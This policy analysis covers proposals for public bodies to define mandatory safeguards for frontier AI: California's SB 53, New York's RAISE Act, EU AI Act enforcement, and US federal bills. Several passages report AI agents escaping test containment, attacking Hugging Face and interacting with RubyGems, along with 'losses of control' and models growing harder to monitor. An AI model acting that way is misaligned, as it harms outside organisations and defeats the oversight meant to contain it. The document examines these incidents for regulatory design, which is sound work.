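# Proposals for regulators and AI safety institutes to define required safeguards for frontier AI

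## What it means for a public body to define required safeguards

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators need a more precise definition. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

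A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. For instance, since May 2025 Anthropic has used classifiers on some of its models to block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon (Anthropic, 2026). These programs screen both what users type and what the model answers, and the company built them mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise.

A developer usually sets out its planned safeguards in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and describes what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy makes if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help create a biological weapon, the company must add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters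 needed to run a copy. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

In nearly all of this, the developer writes the document, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. The proposals examined here would give some of those decisions to a public body. That body might be a regulator, such as the AI Office that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Regulators have legal power to set or enforce binding rules. The body might instead grow out of a safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes test and study models but usually cannot impose binding rules.

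The newest proposals follow a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction. In July, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 losses of control during testing and had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

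### Five degrees of public control

"Let the government set the standard" can mean quite different things. To compare them, suppose a developer has tested how much a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the result is unclear.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models pass most of the biological tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. Given this uncertainty, Anthropic switched its safeguards on. Someone has to decide whether each new model needs safeguards and how well the filters must work once they are on.

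**Publication only.** A law can require a developer to publish a safety framework and leave the contents to the developer. The company then states publicly which biological test results it would treat as dangerous and how it would respond. A company that prefers to train its model to refuse dangerous requests and install no filter can say so and still comply. California's law works this way, and New York's will from January 2027. This is also as far as most legislators have been willing to go. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine state, European, international and company schemes. It found that all of them included a published framework, a risk assessment and some duty of mitigation, while the heaviest state proposals had failed.

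**Endorsement of an industry draft.** Developers agree among themselves on safeguards, for example the test score above which a model gets input and output filters. A public body then adopts the text, perhaps after changes, and accepts that a company which follows it has met the law. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches a broader version of this route, in which developers pilot safety practices with academics and civil society, the practices become standards, and the standards eventually become legal requirements. There is a precedent in EU product-safety law, which has relied on standards for its technical detail since the 1980s. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is only partly an example of endorsement, because developers had a large say in the text but outside researchers chaired working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist,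 led the one on technical risk mitigation. For biological misuse, endorsement would give every signatory the same minimum safeguards, with the obvious risk that these require no more than the companies already do.

A regulator could instead judge each case separately, using a developer's biological test results and the evidence on its filters to decide whether the model is safe enough with that protection. Nobody has to write a general rule first, which suits a field whose tests are so unsettled. But developers cannot tell in advance what will pass, and two developers with similar models may get different answers.

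Courts can already judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate after an incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, and alleges that OpenAI developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public adequately. A judge who agreed would be ruling on one company's safeguards after an attack. This kind of judgement tends to provoke the objection that OpenAI's spokesperson made to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major lab has identified.

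A public body can set minimum requirements that every frontier developer must meet. A rule on biological misuse, for example, might specify the test result that makes filters mandatory and how often those filters must stop a skilled attacker. Writing such a rule is hard because the body must decide in advance how to treat unclear cases, in wording that will apply to models nobody has built yet. It could put the burden of proof on developers by requiring filters unless a developer can show that its model gives no meaningful help with biological misuse. Where the burden is placed determines who bears the consequences of uncertainty. Better tests would reduce that uncertainty but not eliminate it.

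**Licensing.** Under a licence, the developer submits its biological tests and the evidence on its filters, and may not release the model until the public body approves it. If the body is in doubt, the model stays unreleased. Anderljung and colleagues thought licences were justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS.

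In June 2026, the United States came close to licensing frontier AI without passing a law to do so. Federal officials in effect curbed the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls the result a de facto licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. ARI doesn't object to a government stopping a dangerous release, but it wants a clearly defined procedure that developers can prepare for and outsiders can check.

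The episode also shows that, under a licensing system, somebody still has to decide what a model needs to get a licence, either by writing a requirement or by judging each model on its own. A licensing proposal that doesn't cover this leaves the required safeguards undefined.

### Compliance and adequacy

A developer can comply with its safety framework by doing everything it requires, even if the framework requires too little to be adequate. A public body that checks only compliance may therefore report good results every year while the risk grows.

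SB 53 is mostly a compliance law. A large frontier developer must write, publish, implement and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The statute mentions "adequacy of mitigations" only as something the developer reviews before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and no state official has to agree with the developer's conclusion. A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

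Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the developer's exposure depends on how much it promised. A violation will be much harder to show if the developer committed only to "appropriate measures" than if it committed to tested biological filters.

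New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeats California's list of ten topics almost word for word. The legislature has already softened the act, cutting the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York goes further than California in one respect, by creating an office inside its Department of Financial Services with power to make rules. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), says the office may adopt rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The only new duties the text mentions concern information. On a plain reading, the office could therefore make a developer disclose more about its biological filters but could not make it install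 any, though an ambitious office might try to interpret "implement" more broadly.

A dispute from February 2026 shows how far a compliance law reaches. OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, which chief executive Sam Altman said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework called for special safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them and had therefore broken SB 53.

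OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and that this model could not. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

So the argument was about how to interpret a passage that OpenAI had written, in light of tests that OpenAI had chosen. SB 53 gave nobody the power to decide whether a model with that much hacking ability *ought* to have the extra safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That leaves out the incident reports the law also requires, but it fairly describes how the law treats safeguards.

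Under California's law, loss of control over a model counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the other triggers for mandatory reporting are nearly as narrow. The law did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, and State Senator Scott Wiener, its main proponent, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). By late August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, was asking California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

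In July 2025, legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to retain an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before passage. New York dropped a similar duty after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept one in its own frontier law. Independent auditors would make compliance claims more believable, but an audit against the developer's own framework still measures only compliance. Judging whether the safeguards are adequate requires a standard from outside that framework.

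ARI says that no existing law, and no proposal made by the time it wrote, requires a developer's safety practices to adequately address the risks. That looks right for the state laws in California and New York, but it is too sweeping for Europe. The EU AI Act imposes a broadly worded duty to assess and mitigate risk, and the effect of that duty depends largely on how the AI Office can apply it.

### The case for public authorship

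The argument for having a public body define required safeguards starts from developers' conflict of interest. Safeguards take engineering time, require developers to turn away some customers and delay releases, while much of the harm they prevent would fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face in July. ARI accepts that the companies have the deepest technical expertise and wants it to inform the rules, but would not let those who might benefit from weak oversight write them.

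Anthropic's own reasoning provides some evidence of the conflict. Under its old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a capability threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund report that the company came to see this as a perverse incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached. When the biological evidence is as unclear as Anthropic describes, such an incentive can easily influence even well-meaning people.

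A developer's conflict of interest does not prove that a particular decision was bad. Developers also stand to lose a great deal from a catastrophe, and Anthropic built its biological filters before any American law required them. But because of the conflict, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer's judgement is honest or self-serving.

Developers can also change their own commitments. Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, removed that language, and with it the implied promise to pause. It also moved a security standard, meant to stop state-level adversaries from stealing model weights, from the company's commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It kept the existing biological protections.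 SB 53 was already in force, but it does not prevent a developer from making such changes as long as it publishes a justification.

Anthropic's stated reason was that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, since a company that stopped alone would fall behind and leave the lead to less careful developers. It also said that the US government had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place by itself.

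Williams and Freund were at first rather critical of the change but came to view it more favourably. The old promise had always been weaker than it sounded, because a footnote contained an escape clause, and they think it better to admit a constraint than to keep a commitment that nobody will honour. They also welcome the regular risk reports that the new version introduced. Their remaining complaint is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The text can also change quickly. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more between April and May 2026, though the dates alone do not show whether those revisions weakened anything.

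For anyone designing a public body, Anthropic's stated reason matters more than whether it acted in good faith. If the company is right, even careful companies will tend to weaken their voluntary frameworks just when safeguards become expensive. A rule that binds every competitor removes the pressure to do so, at least among those the law can reach. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pushing harder for regulation.

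Even if every developer were impartial and steadfast, there would be a further reason for a public body to define the required safeguards. Tests can estimate how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, but deciding how much help is tolerable in exchange for the model's benefits to medicine is a judgement about other people's exposure to risk. The people exposed have no vote in a company's safety committee, and current law gives them little information. In California, the public-records act does not cover developers' incident reports or their assessments of the risk from internal use. A public body can at least be made to give reasons, hear objections and answer to a court or a legislature.

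A coalition of twenty organisations and five individuals made this case in a letter to the US Senate on 16 September 2026 (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a wider range than AI safety usually attracts. Citing the summer's incidents and several whistleblower accounts, they asked that any federal framework empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent audits and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. In the terms used above, they were asking for minimum requirements. They did not name an agency or describe any particular safeguard, which leaves that difficult work to whoever drafts the bills.

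Opponents of letting public bodies define the safeguards have serious replies. The people who best understand how frontier models fail mostly work for the companies that build them, so a public body may write rules that miss the danger. Rules also take a long time to make and change, and Anthropic's biological studies were already lagging behind its models. And a government could use its power to hold back unsafe models to punish a company or reward a rival.

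## The EU AI Office: how far existing law lets it set requirements

Unlike the state laws in California and New York, the EU AI Act gives the AI Office grounds to object that a developer's safety framework requires too little. It is less clear how precisely the Office can specify what the framework should require instead, because the Act states the duty in a few lines and leaves the detail to other documents.

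The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not a separate legal entity. Under the Act's definitions (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), every reference to the Office counts as a reference to the Commission, so formal orders and fines are Commission decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms in a recital that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models.

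### From a broad duty to a code

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which could cause harm on a scale that matters to the EU as a whole. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, carries this risk. The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

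The duties in Article 55 contain no numbers and do not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation, so a developer and a regulator could both cite the article to support opposite conclusions about the same biological filter.

Article 56 fills the gap with codes of practice, which developers may sign and follow to show that they meet their duties. Recital 117, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls codes a "central tool" for compliance. *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act) says lawmakers meant the codes to serve until European standards bodies produce harmonised standards for these models. A harmonised standard is a technical document that the Commission requests and then recognises in the EU's Official Journal. A developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

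Following the code creates no such presumption, and its introduction states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the code may have to serve in place of standards for some time, since standards for other parts of the Act are already late. The legislators gave that delay as one reason for amending the law.

Article 56, as adopted in 2024, also allows the Commission to write the detail itself. It can issue "common rules" for carrying out the Article 55 duties if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025, or if the Office judges the code inadequate. The Commission would issue them through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of national representatives votes first. This is the Act's most direct route to safeguard requirements written by a public body, but the Commission cannot use it for now, because the experts delivered the code in July 2025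 and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found it adequate on 1 August.

The stronger reading of the Act seems to be that the Office can change its mind later and so reopen the route to common rules. The Act obliges the Office and the Board to keep evaluating codes, which would serve little purpose if a bad result had no consequences. The recital ties common rules to the position "by the time this Regulation becomes applicable", which suggests a one-off fallback for 2025, but recitals only guide interpretation and do not override the articles. A developer facing expensive common rules would still have good reason to contest this reading in court.

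The adequacy finding affects enforcement because the Commission committed, in its guidelines for model providers, to focus on whether signatories adhere to the code. The Commission may also approve a code by implementing act, giving it "general validity" in the EU. The Act does not define that phrase. Approval would more probably settle the code's standing as accepted evidence of compliance than bind companies that refuse to sign, because Article 55 would still let them prove compliance by other means.

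### Who wrote the safety and security chapter

The code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Independent experts chosen by the Office led the four working groups that drafted the code. Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 participants took part, including academics, civil-society groups and developers. The chairs and vice-chairs published successive drafts for comment, and participants had until 30 March to respond to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The chairs also met developers in separate workshops.

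The companies therefore did not write the code, but they had bargaining power that no other participant had, because a voluntary code achieves little if the leading developers do not sign it. Most of them signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta did not, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who all chaired or vice-chaired groups that worked on the chapter, now advise the AI Office. The European Commission lists them among the 60 independent experts on the Act's scientific panel.

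### What the chapter fixes and what it leaves open

The chapter is strict about procedure. A signatory must write a framework, send it to the Office, assess each model against it and deliver a report on each model by the time of release, or shortly afterwards in some cases. It must also tell the Office when the framework changes. A signatory can go ahead without the Office's approval of any of these documents, so the code is not a licensing system.

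On substance, the balance between fixed and open differs from topic to topic.

| Topic | Fixed for every signatory | Left to the signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Which further risks to add |
| Acceptable risk | Measurable risk tiers set in advance, a safety margin, and no going ahead if the risk is unacceptable | Where the tiers lie, how wide the margin is, and how much risk is acceptable |
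| Safeguards in the model | They must be appropriate and withstand deliberate attack | Which safeguards to use and how often they must succeed |
| Protection of weights | A stated goal that covers outside attackers who do not work for a state, and insiders | How far to defend against the most capable states |
| Testing | State-of-the-art methods, and outside evaluators unless an exception applies | Which tests to run, and whom to appoint |
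| Responsibility | Four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, assurance | Who fills them, and what resources are appropriate |

The second row matters most. A signatory must decide for itself the capability level at which biological risk becomes unacceptable, justify its choice, and hold back a model that reaches that level without enough protection. Two signatories with equally capable models could therefore set different tiers, release their models with different protections, and still both comply with the chapter.

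The chapter limits this freedom by repeatedly referring to the state of the art, by which it means the forefront of research and practice, beyond what is common. Expectations can therefore rise as safeguards improve, without anyone amending the code. For example, because Anthropic already runs classifiers against biological misuse, a signatory that relies on refusal training alone may have to explain why it lags behind.

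The state of the art is a weak standard because even the best available methods may be poor. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, calling current safeguards "entirely inadequate". If Hobbs is right about containing agents, a developer could match every rival and still leave the public exposed. It could then be stopped from proceeding only by the acceptance criteria, which the developer sets itself. Developers also know more than anyone else about what the state of the art is, since they do much of the relevant work.

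The Office can narrow some of this by interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a legal analysis of Commitment 8, the source of the four roles in the table. It compares the commitment's wording with practice in other safety-critical industries and ends with implementation priorities and a detailed checklist. The study is not binding, but a signatory that ignores the checklist can expect questions. No comparable document yet sets out what level of biological or cyber risk the Commission would accept, and writing one would be much more contentious.

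### When a signatory's safeguards are too weak

Suppose a signatory releases a model whose biological test results are unclear, as Anthropic's were. The company has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests but has installed no filters, and its framework counts the risk as acceptable because of that training. The Office considers this too weak.

The AI Office begins with the documents it already has, the framework and the model report. Under Article 91, the Commission can also demand further information, such as raw test results. These may show that the company clearly departed from the code, for example by never checking whether the refusal training survives a determined attacker. The legal breach would still be of Article 55, because the code is not binding by itself, but the company would have lost its main evidence of compliance.

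If the company has done everything in the chapter but chosen a lenient risk tier, the Office must argue that Article 55 requires more than the company's own criteria do. The Office can make that argument because adherence is admittedly not conclusive proof of compliance, but the company would reply that it had followed a document the Commission called adequate.

Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation of the model has produced "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. Article 92 allows the Office to carry out such an evaluation, after consulting the AI Board, when the documents are insufficient for judging compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The panel can issue an alert by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific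 Panel of Independent Experts*. The Office can appoint outside experts and require access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. Christoph notes that a developer that refuses access risks a fine.

Article 93 puts the burden of proof on the regulator, at least for an order to add safeguards, and this limits the Office's power. The evidence is probably good enough if the Office's experts break the refusal training in an afternoon and obtain usable help with a weapon, but it may not be if their results are as ambiguous as the developer's own.

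The Act does not limit how specific an order may be. The Commission could require filters on inputs and outputs, and conceivably a minimum success rate against skilled attackers, if the demand is proportionate and survives review by the EU courts. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The developer would probably offer a remedy first. If it proposes commitments during what the Act calls a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, a procedure that Christoph compares with settlements in EU competition law. The developer would then again have drafted its own requirement, though under pressure and with the Commission able to reject the draft.

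The Commission can enforce these requirements with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The 7% ceiling cited in some news reports applies to practices the Act prohibits outright, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026) explains. When it sets a fine, the Commission must take account of commitments the company made under the code, so signing may also reduce the fine.

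A developer that has not signed the code faces the same orders and the same maximum fine. However, it must demonstrate beforehand "alternative adequate means of compliance", a phrase repeated in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.56*, which the Commission then assesses. In this example, the company would have to explain from scratch why refusal training is enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the code, which makes the code a benchmark even for a company that rejected it. They also warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

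On this evidence, the Office endorses general requirements and can write requirements for individual companies. Outside experts wrote the industry-wide text in negotiation with developers, and the Commission accepted it. The regulator would write an Article 93 order itself, but only after an evaluation, and the order would bind one company on one model. Other developers could learn from the published reasoning but would have no duty to follow it. This arrangement is closest to case-by-case judgement, with a code that narrows what is open to argument.

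### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duties on new models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement, along with a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for firms that build products on the models.

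The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The documents were titled "Simple request for information", and companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered model theft, the access developers give to outside evaluators, and how developers respond to outside safety recommendations and monitor use after release.

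Accounts differ on how many companies had to answer those questions. *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, describes safety and security requests to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reports that this many companies received separate questions about copyright, and that the safety requests went to only some developers of the most advanced models. Euractiv's version fits better with Mätzler's description and with the small number of companies that train such models.

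The summer's incidents then prompted more pointed questions. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the Office judged insufficient, according to the summary in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission has since confirmed its requests for information. Its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, records that the panel contributed questions and that the two companies had to report every instance in which a model breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed in their safety practices as a result. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new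 frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

By early December, the only reported uses of the powers were requests for information. According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer a first request receives another, and only then risks a fine. This start is slow compared with the pace of the incidents, but not unusual for the Commission. When it began to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, it opened several proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks those early proceedings still changed how platforms behaved.

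The incidents have also exposed a dispute about when the Act starts to apply. It excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, and the July attack on Hugging Face came from experimental models. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as product legislation, centred on when a product enters the market. On that view, the Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test.

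The Commission has given two answers that are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". An unnamed official gave Euronews a narrower account, which Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reproduces. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives some support to the first answer because it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The Act's testing exemption also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial, so the exclusion does not cover a model's escape.

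The difference matters for setting requirements because containment has to be in place before an escape, and under the official's version the Commission could act only afterwards. Soares also reports that Brussels has acknowledged that a report from OpenAI is missing. It concerns an incident in May in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has treated that report as mandatory, which is more consistent with the lifecycle view.

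### Proposals to go further

Many of the Office's critics want it to make fuller use of the existing law before anyone writes a new one. In November three European organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they asked the Commission to follow its information requests with the full sequence of evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament from the same party group as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

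Stricter enforcement would test whether safeguards are adequate only where the Office already has a view of what is adequate. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin therefore wants regulators to clarify which mitigations they could require. In Soares's article, Pandit gives the example of restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem. The Commission could publish its position as guidance without reopening the code, and developers would know in advance what an order might contain. However, a company may ignore guidance and wait to see whether the Commission will defend it in court.

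The Office is already doing a version of this for testing. It has published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* and called a workshop for January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a developer for an extended period with access like an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission asks experts about the current state of the art. The code obliges signatories to keep up with the state of the art, so an official account of it could raise what the Office expects of them without a vote. This is efficient, but it gives workshop participants considerable influence, and developers could fairly object if a summary of expert opinion became a duty.

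The Office could more easily seek a revision of the code. Article 56 directs it to encourage and facilitate changes, and the obvious ones would fill the blanks in the table, such as a common risk tier for biological misuse or a minimum standard for isolating agents during tests. But a signatory that dislikes the new text can leave and rely on alternative means of compliance, as Meta has done from the start. The threat of heavier scrutiny gives the Office some leverage, but probably not enough to impose a safeguard that several large developers regard as ruinous.

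Common rules are the strongest option in the Act because they would bind even a developer that declined to sign the code. To use them, however, the Office would have to declare inadequate a code that it organised and the Commission endorsed. That would unsettle the companies that had relied on the code and reward the one that had not. National governments would then vote on the text of the rules. Article 41 also allows "common specifications" for the same duties, but only after the Commission has asked the standards bodies for a standard and they have refused, missed the deadline or delivered an unsatisfactory one. Even then, a developer may use a different solution if it can justify that solution as at least equivalent.

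The Commission says it needs none of this. A spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place", and Virkkunen told Reuters that lawmakers had anticipated new developments by requiring risk assessment, outside expertise and continued monitoring. A good argument for this position is that a broad duty can cover a danger nobody had thought of when the code was written, whereas a detailed rule from early 2025 would hardly have covered hundreds of agents attacking another company. Detailed rules also need people to write and maintain them, and the Office's safety unit has only about 40.

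The other objection is that stricter rules could make Europe less competitive. According to Uuk's summary of New York Times reporting, the Commission's leaders had not yet decided whether to tighten regulation, given the economic and geopolitical harm it could do if other countries did not follow. A developer might respond to demanding European rules by releasing its best models elsewhere first. That concern is strongest for rules that delay a release and much weaker for a requirement that companies isolate their tests properly, which puts them at little disadvantage in the European market.

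The argument for flexibility is persuasive for dangers that are new and poorly understood. It is weaker for biological misuse. Developers have known about that problem for years and at least one has a working safeguard, yet the code still lets each company decide how much risk to accept. Common rules could reasonably start there and stay short, but they could not close the gap in testing. An implementing act can only spell out duties that the Act already imposes. If the courts decide that those duties begin when a model reaches the market, only the Parliament and the member states could extend them to models still in development.

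## The United States: proposals to let a federal agency set the standards

The United States has no federal law comparable to Article 55 and no federal body with the AI Office's powers. CAISI, its expert body on frontier models, may test a model only if the developer agrees, and following the guidance it publishes is voluntary. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Thomas (2026) calls "a nonregulatory standards body" in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*.

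CAISI had no statute of its own in June, when the House science committee voted unanimously to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A Senate bill would also put the centre into law and have it write voluntary testing standards. Bills like these would make CAISI harder to abolish, but developers could still ignore it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the White House's executive order of June 2026 also relies on voluntary clearance before release. Federal officials did restrict models this summer, but they used export controls and informal pressure, and never had to say publicly which safeguards would have been enough.

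A federal agency therefore needs a new law before it can set safeguard requirements, and Congress has several drafts to choose from. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the oldest, a September 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a long discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They reworked its provisions on frontier models into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced in July. OpenAI published a blueprint in June, and ARI published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee,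 set out her principles in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

| Proposal | Who writes the requirement | Who judges adequacy | What the government could compel | Stricter state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI blueprint | A federal regulator, on a fixed cycle | The government, in every phase | Meeting the standards; in an emergency, halts, recalls and specific mitigations | Survives |
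| FRONTIER Act, July text | A new under secretary of commerce, for the contents of frameworks | Private verifiers licensed by the under secretary | Audits and reports; in an emergency, suspension or restriction of a model | Displaced on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Great American AI Act draft | Mostly the developer, in its own framework | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Published frameworks and outside audits | Displaced for three years if it regulates model development |
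| Cantwell framework | NIST | Independent auditors, alongside government testing | An audit before release; penalties undecided | Not among its six principles |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Nobody yet; the Energy Department would propose standards to Congress | The Energy Department tests, but with no pass mark | Access to code, data and weights | No displacement reported |
| OpenAI blueprint | Congress, building on state laws, with methods from CAISI | The developer, after a test by CAISI | A test before release, with a deadline and no veto | Displaced for the same frontier risks |

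### The ARI blueprint

ARI would cover only developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This would limit the scheme to a handful of rich companies. The regulator would have to revisit the computing threshold regularly, because better algorithms will let developers reach the same capability with less computing. In time, it would have to replace the threshold with a definition based on what models can do. The duties would also apply to models that a developer uses only internally, which avoids the European dispute about whether the law starts to apply when a product reaches the market.

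Each developer would publish a framework covering five risk domains:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
- automated AI research and development
- harmful manipulation, such as influence operations by foreign states
- autonomy, which includes misalignment and loss of control

The EU code already requires signatories to address most of this, but it does not list automated AI research as a separate risk. For each domain, the developer would have to explain how it tests, why those tests are good enough, which results would require it to act, and when it will notify the authorities. Congress would write the five domains into the statute, so the regulator could add domains but not remove them.

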